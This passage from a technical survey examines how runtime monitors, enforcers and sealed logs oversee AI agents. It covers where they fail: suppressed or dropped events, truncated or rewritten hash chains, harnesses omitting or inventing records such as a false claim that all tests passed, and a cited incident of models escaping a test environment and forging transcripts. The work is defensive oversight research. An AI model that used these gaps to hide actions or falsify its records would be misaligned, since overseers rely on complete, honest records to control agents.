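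A gap can also leave an amount partly known. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows how a monitor can calculate with ranges of values. Suppose the spending cap is 3,000 euros, the recorded total is 1,000, and one transfer of at most 1,000 is missing. The real total is then between 1,000 and 2,000. The enforcer can allow a new transfer of 1,000, because it stays within the cap even if the real total is 2,000. A transfer of 1,500 might exceed the cap, so the answer is "unknown".

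An enforcer can also estimate what the gap contained. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes statistical models that learn a program's behaviour from complete runs and then give the probability that an incomplete run broke the rule. This suits gaps that arise by accident or from switching the monitor off to save time. It works poorly against an attacker who removes only the confidential read, because a model trained on normal runs would probably rate the gap as harmless.

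These methods can calculate what follows from a gap only if the monitor first detects it. Leucker and colleagues assume that the monitor can tell when information stops and when the record becomes reliable again, but an attacker who suppresses events has no reason to reveal where they are missing.

### Two runs that look the same

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra et al., 2026) examines what a monitor can conclude when an attacker controls the delivery of its evidence. In the paper's model, several nodes report numbered events to one monitor. The attacker can delay, reorder or drop any report and can cut off a node entirely, but cannot forge or change a report. The monitor can therefore rely on reports that prove a violation, but it can infer compliance from the absence of such reports only if it has received everything the nodes sent.

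Each verdict has two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". The second grades the evidence as intact, degraded (its order is in doubt), incomplete (events are missing) or unavailable (a node is not reporting). The overall grade is the worst grade of any node. If the monitor finds no violation but the evidence is not intact, it must return "unknown".

This rule is meant to prevent a "silent false all-clear", in which the monitor reports no violation on intact evidence even though one occurred. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues consider this worse than an ordinary missed detection because the reader takes it as assurance that the system has no violations.

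They prove that no monitor in this model can have all three of these properties:

- Sound: it never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not happen.
- Decisive: it never answers "unknown".
- Available: it answers by every deadline.

The proof compares two runs. Suppose a firm's file server reports reads of confidential files, its mail gateway reports messages sent outside the firm, and a separate monitor combines the reports to check the confidentiality rule.

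| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| File server | The agent reads the salary file, and the server reports it | No read, no report |
| Attacker | Drops the report | Does nothing |
| Mail gateway | Reports an outside message | Reports an outside message |
| The monitor receives | The outside message | The outside message |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

The monitor receives the same evidence in both runs, so it must give the same answer. Answering "no violation" would silently miss the violation in run A, and answering "violation" would raise a false alarm in run B. Waiting until the deadline does not help, because the model sets no limit on delays and a late report looks the same as no report. The only sound answer by the deadline is "unknown".

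The theorem covers violations that a fixed set of events can prove and no further event can undo, such as a confidential read followed by an outside message. Proving that a required event is absent, such as the approval for a payment, also requires each node to confirm that it has reported all its events for the period.

### When the theorem does not apply

If all the evidence for a rule is at one node, no report has to travel between nodes and the theorem does not apply. A gateway that handles both the file reads and the outside messages can check the confidentiality rule against its own history. This is a good reason to send all of an agent's calls through one gateway. Splitting them between two gateways, as some AgentCore deployments do, brings back the problem of lost reports. A single gateway still does not solve the problem of actions that bypass it.

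A single gateway may also have to wait for the outcome of a call. If every request must end in a response or an error, as in AgentCore's event definitions, the gateway can at least tell that the outcome is outstanding. If a payment request has been recorded with no response or error, the approval may already have been used, a case LEANGUARD's reservation covers.

The proof also assumes that reports can be delayed indefinitely and that the monitor must decide by a deadline. If every report arrives within a known time, the monitor can conclude after that time that a missing report was never sent. If there is no deadline, the monitor can wait, which is often possible in an audit but rarely when an agent is in the middle of a task.

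### Numbers, periodic reports and silence

When the evidence does come from several nodes, each node can number its own events so that the monitor notices losses. Suppose the file server does this:

| What happens at the file server | What the monitor receives | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It sends events 1 to 4, and event 3 is lost | 1, 2, 4 | Event 3 exists and is missing |
| It sends event 5, which is lost | Nothing | Nothing new, since the last number received is still 4 |
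| At 10:30 it reports that its highest number is 5 | The report | Events 3 and 5 are missing |
| It sends events 3 and 5 again | 3, 5 | The record is complete up to 10:30 |
| It sends nothing more | Nothing | The server may be idle, slow or cut off |

A gap in the numbers proves that an event is missing, because event 4 can exist only if event 3 did, but it doesn't show whether event 3 is lost or merely late. The gap also appears only when a later event arrives. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, uses such gaps as live alarms, with the same limitation. If the report of the confidential read is missing and the file server reports nothing else before the agent sends the message, the alarm may come too late.

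The periodic report covers this case by giving the highest number the node has used and the time of the report. Every event up to that time has that number or a lower one, so the monitor can tell whether it has them all. Basin and colleagues use a similar "alive" message, which a component sends to report that it has done nothing for a while.

If the periodic report doesn't arrive, the monitor has no number to check, so it needs a timeout based on an assumption about how long a report can take. If the timeout is too short, the monitor will flag nodes that are only slow, while a longer timeout delays the detection of nodes that have been cut off. The clock must run at the monitor, because an attacker who cuts off a node also cuts off any timing signal it sends.

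Software sometimes treats missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong, even when no attacker is involved. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in an agent system in daily use, describes a diagnostic tool that could not distinguish between finding nothing and being denied access. The developers changed the tool to record a denied access as a separate observation.

A node that has stopped reporting looks healthy until the timeout expires. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues therefore limit each verdict to the period for which every node has reported. At 10:31, for example, the monitor can report that there was no violation up to 10:30, but it cannot yet give a verdict on the last minute.

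An enforcer could use the same idea by holding an outside message until every relevant node has reported its events up to the moment the agent proposed the message. Reads after that moment cannot affect its text. The delay would be roughly the interval between reports plus the time they take to arrive, and the clocks would have to agree closely.

The monitor must also track which nodes exist. An agent may start helper agents, and a helper that has finished looks the same as one an attacker has cut off. In one experiment, treating lasting silence as departure caused the monitor to give 24 false all-clears without warning. Treating every silent node as still present caused none, but left 27 checks unresolved even though the node's departure had settled them. Both problems disappeared when nodes reported joining and leaving as numbered events.

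### The fault tests

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested their protocol on a simulated surveillance mission by three drones and a ground vehicle, each with a language model as its planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, in which a planted note told the planners to divide up a forbidden task. One vehicle therefore collected a facility's coordinates while the others collected images, communications data and access routes. Each vehicle stayed within its own limits, but the combined events broke the mission's rules. Those rules also limited the group's total radio emissions and required authorisation before a vehicle entered a sensitive zone.

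The mission ran once without faults, once with an important report dropped and once with a vehicle jammed. The three runs contained nine violations. The table also includes an ablation, in which the team removed one detector at a time.

| Monitor | Silent false all-clears |
|---|---|
| A separate monitor on each vehicle | 9 |
| A central monitor that does not check for missing reports | 3 |
| The full protocol | 0 |
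| The protocol without gap detection | 1, when a report was dropped |
| The protocol without the monitor's clock | 2, when a vehicle was jammed |

The separate monitors failed even without faults, because none of them had all the evidence. The ablation shows that neither detector can replace the other, since gap detection did not help with the jammed vehicle and the clock did not help with the dropped report.

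These are small tests with four vehicles. The verdicts treated as correct came from running essentially the same rule code on the events before any were lost, so the tests can show how well the protocol handles missing reports but not whether the rules are right.

Another experiment measured how much data the periodic reports add. With four events per vehicle in each period, full reporting took 364 bytes per vehicle, including 24 for the periodic report. Omitting the periodic report saved less than 7% and caused silent false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks. Sending only the periodic report caused none, but the monitor returned "unknown" in all 69 checks because it could account for the events but had not received them.

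### Where to assign the numbers

Events often pass through a relay or log collector on their way to the monitor. If the collector assigns the sequence numbers and then fails, it can lose events it has not yet sent. Its replacement starts a new sequence, and the monitor cannot tell that the old one included events that never arrived.

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues destroyed such a collector in six simulated runs per design. When the collector assigned the numbers and forwarded events could not be recovered, the monitor gave silent false all-clears for 22 time steps in all six runs. When the nodes assigned the numbers, the false all-clears lasted only 7 time steps, until the affected node's next report revealed the gap. Only limiting each verdict to the time covered by reports eliminated them. To recover the lost events, each node also had to keep its own copies until the monitor confirmed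 receipt.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary software faults. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested an audit log for agents and found that it silently lost 9.66% of records when two writers wrote at the same time and 31.32% when eight did. If each writer had numbered its records before writing them, the losses would have left gaps in the numbering, but numbering the lines of the finished log would have left no gaps.

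### Block, hold or ask

A monitor can report "unknown" and continue, but an enforcer must decide whether a pending action goes ahead. Access-control systems have long had to deal with this problem. For example, the ACAL specification from the standards body OASIS lists "Indeterminate" as a possible decision alongside "Permit" and "Deny". The software that carries out the decision must still allow or block the action. It "fails open" if it allows the action when it cannot decide, and "fails closed" if it blocks it.

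The enforcer must block an action before it happens. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that some systems check only after a tool has run and then withhold its result, but withholding the result cannot undo a payment or recall an email.

To fail closed, an enforcer has to assume the worst about the gap, and the worst depends on the rule:

| Rule | What to assume about the gap | What removes the doubt if the missing event never arrives |
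|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | It contains no approval | A new approval |
| Confidentiality rule | It contains a confidential read | A new session, without the agent's stored context |
| Spending cap | Each missing event is the largest possible transfer | 24 hours without a new gap |
| Single-use approval rule | It contains a payment | A new approval after the gap |

An enforcer that ignores gaps still makes the safe assumption for the approval rule, but the other rules require an enforcer to act on gaps. If a node is silent, the enforcer also doesn't know how many events are missing, so it can't safely estimate spending against the cap and must block every transfer.

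Holding the action is often better than refusing it at once. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a system for agents in engineering work that refuses an action if it confirms a violation, holds it if there is no confirmed violation but a required fact is unknown, and otherwise allows it. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also separates "reject" from "unresolved", although neither lets the action proceed. The distinction is useful because an unresolved case gives the enforcer a reason to request the missing events again.

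For ordinary network losses, the hold can be so short that an agent's user would hardly notice it. In Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues' tests, the median time to a verdict was 3.7 milliseconds. On a connection that dropped 10% of messages, the median rose to 42 milliseconds with automatic resending, and the system lost none of the events it had accepted.

If events do not arrive, the enforcer can hold the action until a person approves it, as Sardianos and colleagues propose for serious alarms. But people may approve out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the figure does not show that the users were wrong. Still, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close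 attention to what they approve.

The person may also have no better information than the enforcer. A prompt that reads only "Allow this email?" encourages them to approve it. It would be more useful to tell them that the file server has sent no reports since 10:30, so the agent may have read confidential files in the meantime. They could then check the server before answering.

### The price of failing closed

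If an enforcer fails closed, anyone who can suppress events can cause an outage. To stop an agent from sending outside messages, an attacker only has to cut off the file server's reports, without forging an event or gaining access to the enforcer. The outage lasts as long as the reports are cut off. If the enforcer failed open, the messages would continue, but the same attacker could have the agent read the salary file and send it out.

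The experiment on reporting overhead gives a rough idea of how often the enforcer would have to block. With full reporting, the monitor returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks (38%). Two of the three runs contained deliberate faults, so the share should be much lower in normal operation.

Whether the outage is acceptable depends on the action. Delaying a large payment or an email with confidential data usually does less harm than a mistake. For the evacuation planners described earlier, blocking a call for a casualty could be worse than breaking a rule about records. The firm should make this choice for each action in advance, because a single default will be wrong for some actions.

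Several measures reduce the cost:

- Block only what the gap can affect. If the file server is silent, the enforcer must hold outside messages, but the payment to Weber depends only on approvals and earlier payments and can go ahead.
- Let nodes keep their events until the enforcer confirms receipt, so that a short interruption ends with a complete record.
- When storage is full, refuse new events openly instead of silently deleting old ones. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) also lowers the stated completeness of a verdict when storage runs short.
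- Use few nodes, since each one is another connection that an attacker or a fault can interrupt.

### A node that skips an event

Sequence numbers reveal a lost event only if the node gave it a number. Suppose the harness numbers its own events, records a request as 1, leaves out the confidential read and records the next tool call as 2. The sequence has no gap and the periodic report correctly gives 2 as the highest number, so every detector in this section would accept the record as intact.

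Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nodes do not falsify their reports, and Basin and colleagues likewise assume that components report correctly. In the surveillance tests, the planted note could mislead the planners but could not affect the software that reported their actions. Similarly, a model that only proposes tool calls cannot affect the software that reports them. But an agent with a shell on the machine where its harness runs might be able to change the harness or its log.

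An honest node can also omit an event that it never observed. The script that reads the salary file outside the gateway leaves no gap in the gateway's numbers. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require a list of the channels that no recorder covers before anyone calls a record complete. If a node under-reports what it did observe, the monitor can discover this only from another party's account of the same activity.

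## Does a signed or hash-chained log solve the problem?

Sealing a log means adding hashes or signatures that reveal later changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites a 2026 incident that gives developers a reason to do this. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and outside investigators found attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts.

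A seal can reveal such changes if someone outside the agents' reach holds part of it, but it can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded, such as the confidential read in the previous section.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it:

previous(k) = H(entry(k − 1))

H is the hash function, and entry(k − 1) is the whole earlier entry, including the fingerprint stored in it. Each fingerprint therefore depends on everything before it. Here is a short chain for the payment run, with invented four-character fingerprints:

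| Entry | Event | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, the finance manager approves a payment to Weber | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 10:05, the agent pays Weber | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 10:07, the agent reads the salary file | 7be2 | e90d |

The log stores the first three columns, and anyone can compute the last. If someone changes the payee in entry 1, the entry's fingerprint becomes 3f58, but entry 2 still contains a41c, so a check fails. Deleting entry 2 or swapping entries 1 and 2 also causes a mismatch.

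Removing entries from the end of the log causes no mismatch. Without entry 3, the log is a valid chain of two entries, and the confidentiality rule lets the next outside message through. Without entries 2 and 3, the manager's approval looks unused, and the agent can pay Weber again. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes biosecurity screening for agents that design DNA, states the general problem that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

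An attacker can also rewrite the log. After changing entry 1, the attacker stores its new fingerprint, 3f58, in entry 2, then computes the new fingerprint of entry 2 and stores that in entry 3. The chain is valid again because the calculation involves no secret, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out. The fingerprint of entry 3 is no longer e90d, but only someone who kept the old value can notice the change.

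### Keys, trees, timestamps and anchors

A secret key stops people who don't have it from rewriting the chain. One option is a keyed code, a fingerprint that only a holder of the key can compute:

code(k) = MAC(key, code(k − 1), entry(k))

Checking a keyed code requires the key that created it, so anyone who can check the log can also rewrite it. A digital signature avoids this because checking it requires only the public key. With either method, the writer can still rewrite the log, and entries missing from the end go undetected because the remaining entries still have valid codes or signatures.

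A Merkle tree summarises a batch of entries in one fingerprint. The writer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry belongs to the batch takes only one hash from each level of the tree, or 14 hashes for 10,000 entries, so an enforcer can quickly confirm that an approval is in the log. An ordinary Merkle tree has no similarly short proof that a confidential read is absent, so the enforcer has to check every entry to apply the confidentiality rule.

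A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that signs a log entry's fingerprint together with the current time. It proves that the entry existed by then, but not when the event happened. If the harness invents an approval at 15:00 and dates it 10:02, a timestamp from 15:05 is consistent with the false date. Timestamping the log regularly makes such backdating harder. If the log timestamped at 14:00 doesn't contain the approval, an auditor has good reason to doubt that the approval dates from 10:02.

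An anchor is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, held by a party who cannot be made to change it. Checking the log against the anchor reveals any change to the entries the anchor covers.

The table shows which changes each method reveals when the attacker can alter the stored log but has no secret key and cannot change the anchor. "Rewriting" means changing entries and recomputing every value that needs no key.

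| Protection | Edit | Deletion from the middle | Reordering | Cutting off the end | Rewriting the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash chain | Yes, except in the last entry | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chain with keyed codes or signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signed entries without a chain or numbers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merkle roots stored with the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within a batch | No |
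| Chain with timestamps stored beside it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only because the new timestamps are later |
| Chain with an outside anchor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies only to entries older than the latest anchor. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) describes a log with regular outside timestamps and acknowledges that the log's operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high and once per mission in a simulator.

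*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) estimates the cost of frequent anchoring on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The estimates are for 100,000 events at one event per second, either on the Ethereum blockchain itself or on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
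|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Even 10 seconds is long enough for an agent to make several payments.

### Four designs compared

Four designs from 2026 differ in who could rewrite the log and who would notice.

| Design | Who writes or signs the log | Where the anchor is | When someone checks the log |
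|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | A gateway on a separate machine writes a chain without a key | Wherever the operator puts it, if anywhere | When the operator asks |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A local recorder writes a chain without a key and signs each anchor | A public blockchain | Afterwards |
| NovaFabric | The operator's collector signs records outside the agent's process | A timestamping service, and a log whose checkpoints independent witnesses also sign | After the run |
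| Brömme's design | Authorised logging components | A blockchain outside the agents' environment | At an audit, after an incident or at intervals |

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) gives the agent no credentials for the gateway's machine, so a hijacked agent cannot reach the log. An administrator can still rewrite the log, and the change can be detected only if the operator has stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere. A decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, including the policy check and two database writes.

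Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Preparing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds, but the recorder can do this in the background. If an attacker takes over the agent's machine, the system protects only the entries it has already anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the system's goals.

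Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, found that the extra running time was too small to separate from normal variation between runs. Each run's record took up 76 kilobytes on average. The system signs records with the operator's key, and whoever controls that key can sign a false record that no later check would detect. The timestamp and the witnesses confirm only when a record existed and that the log has not changed since, so they can't be used to check whether the record is true.

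Brömme proposes anchoring important events, such as approvals and external tool calls, immediately and routine messages in batches. The paper has no measurements. Brömme warns that a compromised recorder could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

### What the tamper tests leave out

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and added the protections one at a time. They also tested a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people.

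| Change | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, Merkle trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final event because no later entry contained that event's hash. The Merkle tree exposed those changes because the verifier still had the hashes from when the recorder sealed the batch. Without an anchor, an attacker who could also replace those hashes would presumably have escaped detection.

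*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested signed records of human decisions about halted agents. It tried nine attacks, such as changing a field, forging the signature or resubmitting an old record, on each of 200 records, and the verifier detected all 1,800 attempts. Each attack targeted a single record, so this result does not show whether the verifier would detect a deleted record or a log with its end cut off.

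The NovaFabric test covered a changed field, a removed seal and an altered timestamp, and verification rejected all three. The aiAuthZ tests covered edits and deletions.

All these tests start with existing records. None leaves out an event before the recorder seals it.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured completeness separately, with more worrying results. For ten scenarios with a software-release agent, the evaluation listed the kinds of event that each record should contain, such as model calls, network calls and approvals. On average, the records contained 65% of these kinds. This figure measures coverage of kinds of event rather than individual events. The system can't yet capture some kinds, but it recorded all 130 model calls and all 430 tool calls that the scenarios expected.

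An earlier version recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals, and it gave no error message. A signature or hash chain on those records would still have been valid. An enforcer reading them would have blocked every action that needed an approval and missed every read of a confidential file.

The fault came from software errors, but NovaFabric can also drop events by design. Recording must never delay the agent, so the system drops or summarises events when local storage is full. That may be reasonable for a log meant for later analysis, but for an enforcer it would create the gaps discussed in the previous section.

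### Two histories with the same sealed log

Zhao and colleagues prove that better signing or hash-chaining cannot solve this problem. In their model, an agent and its operator write their own log and may leave out actions, but they never record one that did not happen. Independent parties, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record everything that passes through them.

An auditor has to judge the claim that every email in some period had a valid grant, using only the agent's log. Two histories are possible:

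| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Sent emails A and B, both with grants | Sent A and B with grants, and C without one |
| What the agent logged | A and B | A and B |
| Chain, signatures and anchor | Valid | Valid, and identical to those in history 1 |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

As in the team's proof about approvals, the auditor has the same evidence in both histories, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable".

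The same argument applies to any number of emails. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with the same log and one more email, which the agent sent but did not log. An auditor who relies only on the agent's log can therefore never confirm the claim.

Signatures, hash chains and anchors can't reveal an event that was never logged, because the writer computes all of them from the logged entries. Email C was never an entry, so the outside party receives the same fingerprint in both histories, even if the log is anchored every second.

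The limit applies only to confirming compliance. A sealed log can still help prove a violation. For example, it may record an email for which the authorization server's complete log contains no grant.

An enforcer that relies on the sealed log faces the same limit if the log leaves out a confidential read.

The proof assumes that the agent can act without leaving a trace in an independent record. A gateway that every email must pass through removes that possibility for emails.

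### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the document agent from the tx-23 example, which needs a grant from a person to send emails with attachments. In one part of the example, the agent's log has a valid chain and valid signatures and contains three such emails to outside addresses. The mail gateway's log contains four from the agent's account, and the authorization server has no grant that matches the fourth.

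The extra email has several possible explanations:

- The agent sent it by a route that its log does not cover.
- The agent's log dropped the entry before sealing it.
- Someone removed the entry later and rewrote the chain. The operator had no outside anchor, so a valid chain does not rule this out.
- A person sent it from the same account.

An anchor after every email would have ruled out only the later rewrite. The gateway's log shows that someone sent the fourth email, but not who. If a person sent it, the policy for the agent's emails does not apply. The verdict is therefore "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway also record which program sent each email, which would distinguish the agent's emails from a person's.

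Financial auditors have long used separate tests for whether recorded sales happened and whether the books are complete. For the first, they start from the books and look for supporting evidence. For the second, they start from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. A seal only ensures that the books have not changed since they were sealed, so it helps with neither test.

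Signing or hash-chaining a log also cannot recover lost records. For another email in the example, tx-31, the agent's log lists no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. A hash chain would show that records were missing, but not whether the grant was among them.

### Checking the seal before the decision

A signature or hash chain protects enforcement only if the enforcer checks it before deciding. Suppose someone with access to the stored history deletes the record of the 10:05 payment to Weber, and the agent proposes a second payment at 10:20. If only an auditor checks the chain, the enforcer finds an approval that looks unused and allows the payment. The auditor discovers the broken chain that evening, after the money has gone. If the enforcer had checked the chain first, it could have treated the break like any other gap in the history and blocked the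 payment.

None of the papers on the four designs describes such a check before each action. For example, aiAuthZ decides whether to allow a call based on the user's role, the call's arguments and recent call counts, and it checks its chain only on request.

The check can take little computation, because an enforcer that stores the latest fingerprint and the information it has extracted from earlier entries only has to verify new ones. It must store both where an attacker who can change the log cannot reach them. Otherwise, the attacker could cut off the end of the log and replace the stored fingerprint with the older one that matches the shortened log.

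*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that carries out operations for a coding agent. The broker writes a signed, hash-chained record before each operation and does not run the operation if the write fails. When it starts, it checks the existing chain and does not add to a damaged log. This check would not detect missing entries at the end of the log unless someone had kept the latest fingerprint or a receipt, which the broker issues for each record. The broker records the outcome after the operation, so a failure at that point leaves the operation's effect in place with no record of the outcome.

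*Airlock* (2026), a system for confining agents, also waits for the anchor. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after a remote ledger has accepted the record of it, because nobody can undo a connection. File accesses do not wait. This removes the gap between action and anchor for the actions that matter most, but briefly delays each connection. However, the confidentiality rule also depends on the record of the file read. An attacker who could suppress that record before the next anchor might still get the enforcer to allow the connection.

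### What the law and standards require

Zhao and colleagues reviewed the main requirements in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Recording | Tamper evidence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, but not yet applicable | Required | No method prescribed | No test prescribed |
| IETF draft on AI identity management | Working-group draft | Required | Required | No test prescribed |
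| ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging | Final draft | The subject of the standard | Not known | Not known |

Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Under a July 2026 amendment, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it is part of, so a supplier-payment agent may not be covered. The article does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it also does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

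Racioppi interprets the article more strictly and argues that operators must be able to demonstrate completeness and integrity. In Mandato, a proxy handles every tool call, and the tool servers accept connections only from that proxy. The claim to completeness depends on this arrangement, and the sealed log adds only integrity. Racioppi plans to test completeness by restarting the proxy and causing outages, but has not yet published results. The planned version would use timestamps from providers approved under EU law, which would give the log a legal presumption of integrity, though this would not cover events missing from the log.

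The IETF draft states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but this binds only software that claims to follow the draft and creates no legal duty. The draft also lists seven minimum fields for each record, which include the requested action but not its arguments. A payment log could therefore contain every required field and still not show whom the agent paid, so an enforcer could not use it to apply the approval rule.

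ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, a European logging standard, was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues had no access to the text of either.

They propose that such standards require each deployment to name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorization server, for every kind of action with serious consequences. The operator would then regularly check that each entry in the second writer's records has a match in the agent's log, and vice versa.

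## What does a record kept by an independent party add?

An event that the harness never recorded may still appear in an independent record. This is an account of the agent's actions kept by a party that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as a mail gateway or the company that runs the language model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in September and extended in November, compared the records that coding agents' harnesses write with a ledger kept outside the harness.

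### What harnesses record about themselves

Dai and colleagues first audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum. A language model made these verdicts and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked parts of the wider audit, but none of these verdicts.

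The team then gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In 14 others, it added a claim the model never wrote, that every test had passed. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left gaps in its records without any interference. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. It also refuses a reply without recording either when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records, affecting 19 runs. Simultaneous calls explained 21 of the missing calls, and rejected arguments explained 14. The other two were unexplained.

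SWE-agent never carried out the calls it refused, so leaving them out of the record doesn't affect rules about completed actions, such as the spending cap. It does affect rules about failed attempts, such as the earlier AWS example of pausing transfers after a refused lookup, because the refusal would be missing from this record.

Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. The team checked 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

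### Readers and altered records

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues used records of fourteen programming tasks, each limited to seven minutes. They altered 115 records, each in one place, by removing, changing or inventing an item. They refined their method until a model shown the original and altered copy side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Each reader then judged single records without seeing the other version.

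| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also called two in five clean records altered.

Missing replies were especially hard to notice. The team asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 accurate ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 accurate ones. Claude doubted all 14 records with the invented sentence, but when the team asked it only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the sentence every time as the agent's own report.

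The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Claude classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check put the share at 69%. The gap was much wider for Gemini (96% against 41%) and DeepSeek (94% against 48%). This is a reason not to rely on a language model to judge, before each action, whether a history is reliable.

### Comparing two records in both directions

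Whatever a harness writes in its log, it has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities from outside:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply.
2. A separate process logs every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. Another process copies the harness's record as it grows, so that later edits show.
4. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into items, such as a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output.
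5. The script looks for each ledger item in the harness's record. If an item is missing there, the harness left it out.
6. The script looks for each item of the harness's record in the ledger. If an item is missing there, someone invented or changed it.

Both directions are necessary. With aider's false records, step 5 found the 14 missing replies and step 6 found the 14 invented sentences.

The comparison matches text and needs no judgement from a model, but it requires some exemptions. A harness may legitimately record text that it never sends to the model, such as a notice that the run has ended. The team based exemptions on an item's place in the record or how it matches the ledger, never on its wording, because an attacker could include exempt words in a false entry.

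The table shows the results. "Wrongly flagged" means that step 6 reported an invention or a change in an unaltered record.

| Records tested | False or altered records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with Claude, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
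| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figures for the DeepSeek runs are hard to interpret. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these alarms concerned the final tool output of a run, which the harness records but never sends to the model. The figure fell to 1 after the team added more exemptions, but they wrote some of these after reading the same records.

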